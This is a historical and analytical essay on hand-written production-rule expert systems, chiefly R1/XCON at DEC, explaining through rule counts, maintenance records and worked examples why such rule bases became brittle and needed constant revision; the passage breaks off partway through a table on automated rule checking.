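# Brittleness of hand-written rule systems: why they needed constant revision, and what this shows about specifying behaviour by rules

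## How a production-rule system works and what it promised

A production-rule system is a computer program that stores its knowledge as IF-THEN statements and reaches an answer by applying them, one after another, to the facts of a case. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the mid-1980s they had used it to diagnose infections, work out the structure of molecules and configure computers. Most of these programs were expert systems, which *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog* (Hillyer, 1985) defined as programs that solve the difficult problems a human expert solves. The method was attractive partly because an expert could supply knowledge a piece at a time, without planning the whole program in advance. But the builders had to keep revising the rules, sometimes for as long as a system was in use. The reasons for this still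 matter because people still try to specify behaviour by writing rules, including in the instructions they give to language models.

### The match, choose and act cycle

A production-rule system has three parts. The rule base holds the production rules, each with conditions on its IF side and actions on its THEN side. Working memory holds the current facts about the case, which every rule can read and change. The interpreter is the program that applies the rules to the facts. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes the interpreter's cycle in OPS5, a programming language for rule systems. The interpreter finds every rule whose conditions hold in working memory (match), selects one of them (conflict resolution), carries out its actions (act) and begins again. It stops when no rule matches.

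Take an invented rule base for a mail room:

- Rule 1: IF the parcel contains glass, THEN record that it is fragile.
- Rule 2: IF the parcel is fragile and has no container yet, THEN choose a padded box.
- Rule 3: IF the parcel is fragile, weighs more than 10 kg and has no container yet, THEN choose a wooden crate.
- Rule 4: IF the container is a wooden crate, THEN assign the parcel to the freight carrier.

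Working memory starts with the facts that the parcel contains glass and weighs 12 kg. On the first turn only Rule 1 matches, so the interpreter carries it out, adding to working memory the fact that the parcel is fragile. On the second turn Rules 2 and 3 both match. (Rule 1 still matches too, but most interpreters don't let a rule act twice on the same facts.) An interpreter that is set to choose the more specific rule carries out Rule 3, which adds the wooden crate. On the third turn Rules 2 and 3 no longer match, because the parcel now has a container, but Rule 4 does, and it sends the parcel to the freight carrier. After that nothing new matches and the run ends.

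Rule 4 ran after Rule 3 because Rule 3 left a fact in working memory that satisfied Rule 4's condition. Neither rule mentions the other, and the rules can affect one another only through working memory. In Rule 2, the condition "has no container yet" is control knowledge, because it keeps the rule from acting once another rule has settled the container. The rest of Rule 2 is domain knowledge, something true of parcels. Without the "has no container yet" condition, the interpreter will sooner or later add a padded box to a parcel that already has a crate.

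In a conventional program, the procedure now running decides what runs next, usually after checking a few variables. A rule interpreter instead checks the entire rule base against the entire working memory on every cycle, so in principle any rule may come next. The system can therefore respond to any change in the facts within a single cycle. Davis and King considered this difference fundamental in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, which began as the 1975 Stanford memo *An Overview of Production Systems* and was published in 1977. The repeated checking takes more computing time. It also, as they admitted, makes the program harder to follow on paper, since the reader has to recheck all the rules at every step too.

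The mail-room program ran forwards, from known facts to whatever followed from them (forward chaining). An interpreter can also run the same rules backwards from a goal (backward chaining). Suppose the goal is to find the carrier. Rule 4 is the only rule that assigns one, and it depends on the container, so the container becomes the new goal. That leads to Rules 2 and 3, which depend on whether the parcel is fragile, and so to Rule 1, which depends on the contents. No rule concludes what a parcel contains, so the program puts the question to the user. If the answer is "books", the interpreter abandons this line and never asks for the weight. (It also finds no carrier, because nobody has written a rule for books.)

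Hillyer explained that backward chaining suits diagnosis and classification because they have few possible answers, so it is practical to start from each answer and look for data that would confirm or refute it. Forward chaining suits problems with many possible end states, and programs that have to react to outside events or run without a final goal. Some systems combined the two.

Conflict resolution is needed when several rules match at once. According to Forgy, the methods in OPS5 served three purposes. They stopped the interpreter from applying one rule to the same data forever, as happened in early systems. They favoured rules that matched the most recent facts, so that a system was unlikely to leave a subtask for earlier work. And they favoured specific rules, on the grounds that a rule that applied in few cases was more likely to be the right one when it did apply. Forgy valued these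 methods because they let a programmer add a rule to an existing set and have it run at the right time. Other interpreters took the rules in a fixed order or followed a separate table of priorities. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, mostly avoided choosing between rules by running every rule relevant to the current goal and combining their conclusions. It used numbers from −1 to 1 to record how strongly the evidence counted against or for each fact.

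### From Post to the commercial expert systems

The logician Emil Post proposed production systems in 1943 as a general model of computation. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) credited Allen Newell with bringing them into artificial intelligence after he saw their power in Robert Floyd's work on formal languages and compilers. Newell wanted to use them in psychology. The rules in one of his models had to reproduce how long people take to decide whether a symbol belongs to a short list they have just memorised. In 1972 he and Herbert Simon argued that rules describe human problem solving well because the mind is organised in much the same way, though they conceded that they could not yet prove it.

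Expert systems came out of conversations between Newell and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford in the 1960s. Feigenbaum was working with Joshua Lederberg on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of an unknown organic compound from its fragments in a mass spectrometer. He began to argue for writing the program's chemistry as rules. Psychological modellers had wanted rules that reproduced human mistakes, but Feigenbaum's group wanted correct answers and did not need the program to think like a chemist.

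MYCIN followed in the early 1970s, also at Stanford. Its builders first tried to represent medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but found infectious disease too ill-structured for that. They turned to rules, which their two medical experts found easier to understand and criticise. The program grew to about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables. Doctors never used it routinely, but in a comparison on difficult cases, outside specialists disagreed with its recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own infectious-disease experts.

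At Carnegie-Mellon, Forgy, John McDermott, Newell and Michael Rychener designed the first of the OPS languages in 1975, and McDermott later built R1, the computer-configuration program also known as XCON. In March 1984, Newell wrote in his *Foreword* to the collected MYCIN papers that expert systems had transformed the field, entrepreneurs were rushing to capitalise on the research, and Japan was planning a "Fifth Generation" of computers. He called MYCIN the "granddaddy of them all", though he noted that the Stanford group preferred to give DENDRAL that title. The group had removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and kept the interpreter as a shell called EMYCIN, which others could fill with rules for pulmonary testing, structural engineering or tax advice. Filling such shells became known as knowledge engineering, which involves questioning experts and turning what they say into rules.

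### Separate, readable pieces of knowledge

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that they had meant each MYCIN rule to be a chunk of knowledge that a person could use, understand or modify independently of the others. They traced this aim to John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for an "Advice Taker", a program that people would improve by telling it new facts rather than by reprogramming it. A user could type a new rule into MYCIN's editor and change the program's behaviour at once. This sped up work with the experts, who could see at each meeting the consequences of the rules they had stated at the last one. The rules were also meant to be readable. When a doctor asked why MYCIN needed an item of information, the program displayed the rule that had led to the question.

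Davis and King gave the best argument that rules are separable. They called a program highly modular if a programmer can add, delete or replace any unit without unanticipated changes to the others. In a conventional program, a new procedure does nothing until the programmer changes other code to call it, and removing a procedure generally cripples the program. Rules avoid both problems because they don't call each other. Each rule includes the conditions under which it is relevant, and Davis and King expected many rule systems to keep behaving reasonably as someone removed rules one at a time. They thought expert systems would tolerate this better than psychological models, because the rules in expert systems often overlap, whereas a modeller keeps only the minimum set that reproduces the behaviour.

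This argument shows that a programmer can add a rule without editing the others, but not that the others will still have the same effect, which the definition also requires. Davis and King supplied much of the evidence for doubting that they will. On their account, how safely a programmer can add a rule depends on the interpreter. With backward chaining like MYCIN's, the order of the rules hardly matters and one can "throw the rule in the pot". Where the interpreter takes rules in a fixed order, a rule's position can greatly change how the program behaves. Some versions of Newell's models of the memory task differed only in having two rules swapped, yet behaved very differently. In a small program for adding two digits, which Davis and King took from Donald Waterman, moving the fifth rule ahead of the first would have stopped the program from adding at all.

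The same small program shows the limits of the rules' readability. As a conventional procedure, it takes five lines and the loop is obvious. As rules, it needs a condition that amounts to "the second number is known, but nobody has yet started counting up from it", because the interpreter keeps no record of which steps it has already taken. A reader can understand each rule alone but will find it hard to see how the whole set behaves. Thomas Moran had this problem with his rule-based model of how people visualise a map. His rules passed signals by leaving tags in working memory, and he reported that "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track". He found the program very difficult to alter, because every change meant readjusting the signals.

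By 1985 Hillyer was using the term "additivity" for the hope that new rules would extend a system without disturbing the old ones. He warned that additivity could be hard to achieve in systems that rely on many carefully arranged interactions between rules.

### Problems that suit rules

Davis and King thought rules suited some problems better than others. Any procedure can also be programmed as rules, so they asked where rules would be natural and where they would be awkward, and they gave three conditions.

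Production rules are best suited to subjects that consist of many independent states, as clinical medicine largely does, rather than subjects that follow from a few unifying laws, as much of physics does. Rules handle details well but are poor at expressing what the details have in common. For example, one can write addition as a separate rule for every pair of digits, but those rules leave no obvious place to state that the order of the digits makes no difference.

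Rules also suit problems with a simple flow of control. Independent actions need little communication, and working memory can carry it. Loops, branches and interacting subgoals need one step to invoke the next explicitly, which rules can do only indirectly, for example with Moran's tags. When one rule left a marker solely to trigger one other rule, Davis and King took this as a sign that either the problem was unsuited to rules or the programmer had divided it up badly.

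Finally, it should be possible to state the knowledge without also stating how the program will use it. A fact such as "This organism is sensitive to penicillin" can be stated this way, but step-by-step instructions for reaching a goal cannot, because they already specify how the knowledge is used.

MYCIN's own task only partly met these conditions. Diagnosis could be expressed well in rules, but choosing a combination of drugs could not, because it meant comparing whole candidate treatments and minimising across them. Buchanan and Shortliffe recorded that the team wrote this part as a few rules that called specialised procedures. Even diagnosis did not fully meet the third condition, because some medical rules turned out to contain strategy as well as medicine.

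### Brittleness and maintainability

People who complain that rule systems were fragile often confuse two faults, brittleness and poor maintainability. A brittle system fails abruptly on cases the rule writers did not foresee. A poorly maintainable one is hard to change without breaking what already worked. A system can have either fault without the other.

MYCIN was brittle even though it was fairly easy to change. McCarthy, deliberately trying to make it fail, told the program that a culture had come from the amniotic fluid of a male patient. MYCIN accepted this, which no doctor would have done. Nobody had thought to exclude the combination, and the program had no general knowledge of the human body that would have ruled it out. MYCIN already had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, and adding a similar rule would presumably have closed this gap but left others open.

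The first version of DENDRAL stored its chemistry in ordinary procedures. According to Davis and King, that version proved so inflexible that the group rewrote the entire system as rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe say only that much of the program's knowledge was rewritten this way. Either way, the group turned to rules to make the program easier to change, not because it had failed on unforeseen compounds.

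The early builders were relaxed about gaps in their rules because they planned from the start to revise them. Buchanan and Shortliffe expected the first version of any large rule base to be an approximation, since experts in a field like medicine have not codified what they know. They thought the way to improve it was to run real cases, find the wrong conclusions and correct the rules behind them. A brittle system is tolerable under this plan if each repair takes little work and leaves earlier repairs intact. If repairs begin to interfere with one another, each gap that users find takes more work to close than the one before it, and the ease of adding rules no longer makes up for the system's brittleness.

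## R1/XCON: ten years of revising a computer-configuration system

R1 is the best-documented case of a rule system that needed constant revision. McDermott began work on it in December 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, and DEC's engineers were still rebuilding it in the late 1980s. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott described its first two years stage by stage and gave the number of rules at most stages. As the program's author, he had reason to present it favourably, but he openly reported his wrong guesses and other people's complaints.

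### The task

DEC let customers choose individual components instead of picking from a few standard models, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Before an assembly plant could build one, its technical editors had to check that the parts on the order would work together, add whatever was missing and decide where each part went. They gave the resulting diagrams to the technicians who assembled the machine. The work was slow, and DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program to do it.

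At first, R1 configured only one model, the VAX-11/780. It took a customer's order and produced diagrams showing how the components, about 90 in a typical system, fitted together. Customers could choose from about 420 components, according to McDermott's technical report *R1* (1980). A configurer needed about eight facts about each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support, which made more than 3,300 facts in all. R1 kept these facts in a database and the constraints on combining components in its rules.

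The constraints were detailed and full of exceptions. Many of the VAX's circuit boards, or modules, connected to a shared line called the unibus. These modules plugged into slotted frames called backplanes, which went into boxes, which went into cabinets. A backplane had four or nine slots. A nine-slot backplane could usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third in a box, because those two drew power from different regulators. The modules also had an ideal order, which depended on their priority and speed. If the next module in that order did not fit into the space left, the configurer had to either leave slots empty or take a module out of turn, depending on how much room remained in the box and how much harm the change of order would do.

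McDermott translated one of the rules for this subtask into English. In slightly simpler words, it ran:

- IF the current subtask is putting unibus modules into the backplanes of a box,
- and R1 has chosen the module to place next,
- and that module is a multiplexer, which connects terminals to the computer,
- and the multiplexer has no panel space yet,
- and working memory shows the type and number of slots it needs,
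- and a backplane of the right type has that many slots free,
- and working memory shows the load on that backplane and its position in the box,
- THEN begin the subtask of checking that there is panel space for the multiplexer.

This rule interrupts one subtask to begin another, because a multiplexer needs room on a cabinet panel as well as slots in a backplane. In his 1980 report, McDermott counted 480 rules that he had extracted from DEC's experts. Of these, 96 began a subtask, as this one does, and 384 added something to a partly finished configuration.

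McDermott had expected R1 to need some rules that proposed a placement and others that accepted or rejected it, but he found that it could do without the second group. If R1 took the components in a suitable order, and had enough rules to choose correctly at each step, it never had to undo anything. This made R1 efficient, but it also meant no rule checked the finished configuration. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. When a rule was wrong or missing at one of those steps, the mistake could stay in the diagram until a person noticed it.

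### From 250 rules to 750

The first version took about three person-months. McDermott spent several days at DEC learning the basics from Dick Caruso, an engineer who had already divided the task into subtasks, and went home with two configuration manuals. In April 1979 he demonstrated a prototype with about 250 rules to some 60 people at DEC. It configured simple orders correctly. From its mistakes on harder ones, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed and that four or five more months would be enough.

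The guess became a commitment that McDermott would deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and that people could easily modify to handle the rest. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare.

During those months, McDermott ran R1 on a set of orders and showed the output to DEC's configuration experts. When an expert objected, the two of them discussed the problem until they could describe the situations in which R1's action was wrong and say what it should have done instead. McDermott then wrote several new rules. One corrected the mistake, and the others covered related situations that the mistake had brought to the expert's mind. He then ran more orders and repeated the process.

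Because the interpreter gave priority to more specific rules, McDermott could often handle an exception by writing a narrower rule and leaving the general rule unchanged.

By the end of September R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the number had tripled, since the prototype could already configure whole systems. R1 had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. The exact ratio is doubtful, because the number of rules is a poor measure of knowledge. A few months later, he and three colleagues needed only 500 rules to do the same work and a little more. But he had been able to write the rules for ordinary cases from two manuals and a few days of explanation, whereas he learned the exceptions one at a time, as R1 made mistakes. McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply much of what they knew only when a wrong answer showed them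 what was missing.

The experts were also poor judges of whether they had told McDermott everything relevant. For two of the subtasks they swore that they had, so he wrote those parts as ordinary procedures in the programming language LISP, which is a reasonable choice when nothing more will need adding. The experts were wrong, and he later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

### Fifty test orders and a year of problem reports

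In October and November 1979, DEC tested whether R1 could take over from the company's technical editors. Six experts examined R1's output for the 50 most recent orders, in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details finer than the human configurers worked out. The experts were impressed and thought R1 likely to do better than people, whose attention lapses. DEC decided to put R1 into regular use.

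The test was less reassuring than it seemed. If the 12 mistakes were in 12 different orders, R1 configured 38 of the 50 orders correctly, or 76%, barely above the level McDermott had promised. The program also changed during the test, because McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected the rules and the database after each batch and reran the orders R1 had got wrong. Rerunning them could show that the repairs worked on those orders, but it was weaker evidence of how R1 would do on the next 50.

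R1 went into regular use in January 1980. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became its supervisor and checked every diagram before it went to the technicians. From May, DEC asked supervisors to fill out a form whenever they believed that R1 had configured a system incorrectly. By the end of the year they had filed forms on about 40% of the orders. An engineer traced each report to its cause, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes:

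- a component description in the database was wrong;
- a rule was wrong;
- a rule was missing;
- somebody had entered the order incorrectly;
- the supervisor was mistaken and there was no problem.

If each class made up a fifth of the reports, each accounted for about 8% of orders. Wrong or missing rules would then have caused problems in about 16% of orders, and wrong component descriptions in another 8%. R1 did not cause the problems in the remaining reports, so it would have failed on roughly a quarter of its orders, about as often as it had, at worst, in the test.

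Many people at DEC were disturbed because they had expected R1 to reach at least 90% soon after the test. McDermott attributed the shortfall to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. This was ordinary brittleness, since he had fixed every fault that the 50 test orders exposed, but new orders brought combinations that nobody had tried. However, the two sets of figures do not show whether R1 was getting better or worse, because orders had grown more complex by June 1980, R1 spread to all of DEC's US assembly plants, and supervisors could report only the errors they noticed.

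### A rewrite to 500 rules, then growth to 850

In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of the rule language. A straight translation would have taken a few weeks, but they spent about four person-months because the previous year's additions had left the rule base in poor shape. Some rules duplicated others, groups of rules did what one general rule could do, and R1 sometimes did easy things in complicated ways.

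The new version had about 500 rules, a third fewer than before. The team dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was finished, because R1 turned out not to need them. Another 50 had fetched information from the database, and OPS5 made them unnecessary. The team removed about 150 more by cutting duplication, finding generalisations and simplifying R1's strategies. They added about 50, half for new abilities and half to replace the LISP procedures.

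McDermott had not expected the rewrite to take so long or to shrink the program so much. He still thought that a system like R1 had to grow piece by piece, because experts revealed their knowledge that way. But he now also thought that this was likely to make the rule base convoluted and hard to read, and that R1 would probably need more than one rewrite. His 1980 report had listed as one of the project's two main lessons that refining and extending a production-rule system was "quite easy". Both views fit what had happened, because each new rule took little effort to add but the rules as a whole became harder to follow.

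In July 1980 a manager at one of the plants complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders. This surprised McDermott, since DEC had wanted the program largely for that purpose. But when an order was incomplete, the plant assembled whatever it could from the parts listed and meanwhile asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams showed a completed machine that the plant was not yet going to build. About 20% of orders were incomplete. McDermott and two colleagues had R1 record which components depended on missing parts and then configure the order a second time without them. The change took less than a person-month and about 50 rules.

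In this case, R1's rules did what DEC had asked for, but the request had left out how the plant worked. R1 would have passed a test against that request, and the experts who checked its diagrams in 1979 had not raised this problem.

The same plant then asked for R1 to handle customers who ordered many nearly identical systems and wanted them arranged for a particular purpose. R1's rules were written for typical use. The Carnegie-Mellon team added about 100 rules that detected when such a customer's requirement applied, changed working memory to satisfy it, and let the ordinary rules continue from there. The team left almost all of the existing rules unchanged.

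McDermott regarded these two extensions as good evidence for rules, because nobody had planned for either and both required virtually no change to what was already there. His claim supports part of what Davis and King had argued about modularity, with evidence from a factory rather than a small laboratory program. The claim rests on his own judgement, though, and both extensions were easy because neither required the old rules to reach different conclusions from the same facts. The second pass reused the old rules on a reduced order, and the customers' requirements changed the facts on which the old rules worked.

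A new group of users prompted a third extension. R1 had always laid out a system's cabinets in a straight line, as if the room were endlessly long, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. This mattered more once DEC planned to move R1 into its sales offices, where staff could find out about the customer's room. Two people at Carnegie-Mellon spent about three months adding about 100 rules for floor layout.

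In response to problem reports, developers added roughly 100 more rules to give R1 knowledge it had lacked. By December 1980 it had about 850 rules, 350 more than in June.

### From 850 rules to 6,200

In January 1981 DEC took over all further work on R1, for which it had set up a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain the rules and three to fit R1 into the company's procedures. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), based on a 1983 conference talk, describes the handover from DEC's side. Most of the group were engineers with no expertise in artificial intelligence, and none had used the rule language before. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie-Mellon, before they could maintain R1 themselves. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system nobody updated would soon be obsolete.

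The program kept growing as DEC applied it to more machines. In October 1980 two members of the group extended it to a second VAX model, and by the time of Polit's talk it handled every VAX-11 that DEC made in the United States, along with some orders for other machines. Judith Bachant of DEC and McDermott published a further history, *R1 Revisited*, in 1984. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history, takes its rule counts for 1982 and 1983 from that paper. By 1987 R1 had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

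Histories of R1 often give a single figure for its size, commonly 2,500 rules. That was right for only a short time.

| Date | Rules, approximately | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
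| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The two counts for 1983 are hard to reconcile unless DEC added some 800 rules within a few months or the sources counted differently. The KubeDojo figures are second-hand and less reliable than the others. But the overall growth is clear enough, since R1 was more than seven times as large in 1987 as at the end of 1980.

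If half of 6,200 rules changed each year, DEC's staff were revising about 3,100 rules annually, or roughly 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues judged R1's performance satisfactory but reported that it was becoming steadily harder to change. By then, DEC had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was writing R1's successor in it. DEC was still investing in such programs in 1989, when Barker and O'Connor published *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital*. The paper drew on a decade of work by DEC's team, which had by then built a set of configuration systems.

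### How well R1 worked

By most accounts, R1 was a commercial success throughout these years of revision. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, says it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95–98% accurate and saved about $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave the same savings figure and reported that R1 configured almost every computer DEC sold.

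Neither source explains how these numbers were calculated. An accuracy of 95–98% could mean that R1 made no mistakes on that share of orders, or only that it made none that mattered to the factory. The savings depend on what DEC would have spent without R1. If the accuracy figure is comparable to McDermott's figures for 1980, the revisions achieved a great deal, because R1 went from failing on about a quarter of orders to failing on at most one in twenty while taking on many more kinds of machine.

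DEC's decisions are better evidence of R1's value than the round numbers. The company had tried conventional programs and given up on them. It put R1 into all its American assembly plants within a year, employed a permanent staff to maintain it and, when the rule base became hard to manage, chose to rebuild it as another rule system. A company is unlikely to do that for a program that isn't worth the money. This doesn't prove that rules were the only workable method. McDermott thought it unlikely that conventional tools could have produced a comparable program in nearly as short a time, but nobody tested this with the same experts and budget.

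McDermott was less confident that DEC understood what kind of system R1 was. He had told the company for two years that R1 would need a long apprenticeship, and he believed that people had accepted this. He had also told them that it would keep making occasional mistakes for as long as they used it, as human experts do, but he suspected that they had not understood this. They still thought of R1 as an ordinary program that somebody would eventually finish.

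### Why the rules changed

DEC and Carnegie-Mellon revised R1 for four reasons: DEC's products changed, the rules lacked knowledge that the experts had, people changed what they wanted the program to do, and rules interfered with one another. Only some of these count against writing knowledge as rules, so it matters how much of the revision each caused. The sources allow a fair estimate for 1980, but not much of one for later years.

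New products would have forced changes in any configuration program. The best evidence comes from PROSE, a program that AT&T used to configure telephone equipment, which Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues described in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). PROSE stored most of its knowledge as structured descriptions of products and relied less on rules. DEC had estimated that 40–50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year, and Wright and colleagues found that some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast. Some of the constraints in PROSE came from AT&T's marketing staff, and others existed to make a product easier to order or cheaper to build. These constraints did not follow from the hardware, so someone would have had to add them even to a program with a complete description of the equipment.

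The famous figure that half the rules changed every year is therefore weak evidence against rules. Much of that change may simply reflect how often DEC changed its products. We can't tell how much, because Soloway and colleagues gave one total for changed rules and didn't break it down by reason.

DEC could also handle some product changes without changing the rules, by adding descriptions to the component database. The database grew about 13-fold, from 420 descriptions in September 1979 to 5,500 in November 1983 by KubeDojo's count, while the number of rules grew a little more than fourfold. If the 1983 counts are right, many new components needed only new data, because the existing rules already covered parts of that type.

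In the first year, missing knowledge was the main reason for adding rules. It accounted for nearly all of the 500 rules that McDermott added between May and September 1979. These rules either extended R1's handling of subtasks that it could already do in simple cases or covered types of component for which it had no rules. In the second half of 1980, missing knowledge accounted for about 100 of the 350 new rules. It probably became less of a problem as R1 processed more orders. KubeDojo's summary of the 1984 history suggests that missing and incorrect rules could become rare, while missing component descriptions and product changes continued to cause problems. Each new family of machines presumably exposed more missing knowledge, but no source gives figures for this.

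R1 grew in 1980 more because people wanted new things from it than because its knowledge had gaps. About 250 of the 350 new rules handled the second pass for incomplete orders, the customers' special requirements and the floor layouts. This count covers only six months and leaves out edits to existing rules. It still shows that better interviews with the configuration experts would not have prevented most of the growth in that period. The experts knew how to configure a VAX, but the plant's staff learned what else they needed by trying to build machines from R1's diagrams, and the floor layouts became worthwhile only when DEC decided to give R1 to its sales offices. People would have made the same requests of a conventional program.

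Interference between rules bears most directly on the promise of rules as separate pieces of knowledge, but it is the reason for revision that the sources measure worst. About a fifth of the problem reports in 1980 were classed as wrong rules. This class did not distinguish rules written by someone who misunderstood the hardware from rules that were right by themselves and gave a bad result only in combination with others. The team also removed 150 rules in 1980 by simplifying the program, but that number doesn't measure interference either, since two rules can duplicate each other without doing any harm.

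McDermott's 1981 account suggests that interference caused little trouble at first. He said that R1 had grown in both 1979 and 1980 without major changes to its existing rules, but it still had fewer than 900 rules then. The growing difficulty reported in 1987 concerned a program seven times that size. Interference may have caused much of that difficulty, but so may the amount to read and the number of people involved. Wright and colleagues attributed the expense of maintaining R1 to the number of its rules combined with how fast they changed, and noted that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. DEC's remedy was a new rule language, which could not slow the arrival of new products, so the company must have thought that at least part of the trouble lay in how the rules were written and organised.

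## How adding one rule changes the effect of others

DEC's records are a poor measure of interference between rules, but it is clear from the way an interpreter works how interference arises. A new rule can affect an old one in two ways, even if neither mentions the other. It can change the facts in working memory so that the old rule starts or stops matching. Or both rules can match at once, and the interpreter may then choose the new rule in cases the old one used to handle.

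Through working memory, one new rule can affect several others in turn. Suppose someone wants electronics to be packed in padded boxes, and adds a rule to the mail-room program to record any parcel of electronics as fragile. The rule for heavy fragile parcels now puts a 12 kg computer in a wooden crate, and the rule for crates sends it by freight. Both of these rules now apply to parcels they didn't apply to before, although nobody has edited them.

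Davis and King noted that anyone writing a rule has to allow for a response from any other rule in the system. In practice, that includes rules added later.

### How the interpreter chooses between matching rules

Davis and King listed five criteria that interpreters used for conflict resolution. The most common were order, recency and specificity. Under each of these three, a new rule can change the effect of existing ones.

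When rules have a fixed order, the interpreter applies the first one that matches. Every rule then has unwritten conditions, because it acts only when the rules above it don't match. Davis and King called these conditions implicit context. A new rule near the top of the list adds another such condition to every rule below it.

An interpreter that selects rules by recency prefers the one that matches the newest facts. The programmer can add a new rule anywhere, but whether it runs depends on when other rules added the facts it uses. Davis and King concluded that such rules are easy to add, but it is harder to predict and control when the interpreter will select them.

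Specificity is the criterion that best suits exceptions. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, defined it exactly for their rule language, CLASP. One method of carrying out an operation is more specific than another if the other also applies in every case where the first does. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their lecture slides *KR & R*, illustrated the idea with a general rule that birds can fly and a narrower rule that penguins can't.

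Their slide also has a rule that very heavy birds can't fly. A very heavy penguin matches both this exception and the one for penguins. Neither is more specific, because some penguins are light and some very heavy birds are not penguins. This does no harm here, since the bird can't fly under either rule, but it matters when two exceptions require different actions.

### Two exceptions at once

Take an invented program that places disk drives in cabinets. Model H is a heavy disk that needs reinforced rails.

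- General rule: IF a disk has no place yet, THEN put it in the main cabinet.
- Full-cabinet rule: IF a disk has no place yet and the main cabinet is full, THEN put it in the second cabinet.
- Heavy-disk rule: IF a disk has no place yet and it is a Model H, THEN put it in the main cabinet on reinforced rails.

Each exception is more specific than the general rule, so each works correctly when it applies alone. But when an order includes a Model H disk and the main cabinet is already full, both exceptions match, and neither is more specific than the other. If the interpreter chooses the full-cabinet rule, the disk goes into the second cabinet without the rails it needs. If it chooses the heavy-disk rule, the disk goes into the main cabinet, which has no room for it.

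The interpreter still has to choose, using criteria unrelated to disks. By default, CLASP took the most recently defined method if specificity left a tie. The manual for a rule language from the software company LispWorks describes one setting that favours the rules loaded earliest, those at the top of a file, and another that favours the latest. Under any of these policies, a programmer who moved a rule to tidy the file could change the layout of a customer's machine.

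The repair is a fourth rule:

- Combined rule: IF a disk has no place yet, it is a Model H and the main cabinet is full, THEN put it in the second cabinet on reinforced rails.

This rule is more specific than both exceptions, so the interpreter prefers it and nobody has to edit the other three. McDermott handled many of R1's exceptions in the same way. The repair takes a few minutes once someone has noticed the problem, but ordinary testing may not reveal it. Suppose one order in ten fills the main cabinet, one in twenty includes a Model H disk, and the two are unrelated. Both would occur together in one order in 200. A test on 50 orders, the number DEC used for R1, would probably exercise each exception separately but would miss the combination 78% of the time.

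Two exceptions to a rule give four combinations: neither applies, only the first applies, only the second applies, or both apply. Each further independent exception doubles the number, so k exceptions produce up to 2^k combinations, and five produce up to 32. The general rule covers the one combination in which no exception applies, and each of the five exception rules covers the combination in which it alone applies. In the other 26, two or more exceptions apply together. A sixth exception adds up to 32 more combinations, and in all but one of them it applies along with at least one of the others.

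These are upper limits, because some combinations can't occur, and in others the exceptions agree or affect different parts of the result. But the combined rules can also tie with one another. If a programmer has written one for each pair of three exceptions, an order that meets all three exceptions matches all three combined rules, and none is more specific than the others.

Counting pairs of rules gives a rough idea of how the problem grows with the size of a rule base. A set of n rules forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so R1's 250 rules in April 1979 formed 31,125 pairs, and its 6,200 rules in 1987 formed 19,216,900. The number of pairs grew about 617-fold while the number of rules grew about 25-fold. Rules for different subtasks rarely match at the same time, and a rule about cable lengths isn't used to draw conclusions about disks, so most of these pairs were surely harmless, but the few that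 mattered were difficult to find.

### What automatic checks could find

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that searched for such faults. They built it for ONCOCIN, a rule system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. The program looked for four faults:

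- conflict: two rules succeed in the same situation but give conflicting results;
- redundancy: two rules succeed in the same situation and give the same result;
- subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other succeeds whenever it does;
- missing rules: a situation calls for a result, but no rule supplies one.

The program first sorted the rules into sets. The rules in a set all determined the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. The program only had to compare rules within a set, which greatly reduced the work. If 6,200 rules fell into 620 sets of ten, for example, it would need to check only 27,900 pairs. For each set, the program listed every combination of the conditions that its rules used and worked out which rules applied to each combination.

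In the published example, a developer had just added one rule and deleted another, and was checking whether the changes had introduced errors. Seven rules set the dose of cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. The rules used three conditions with two values each, which made eight possible cases.

| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
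|---|---|---|---|---|
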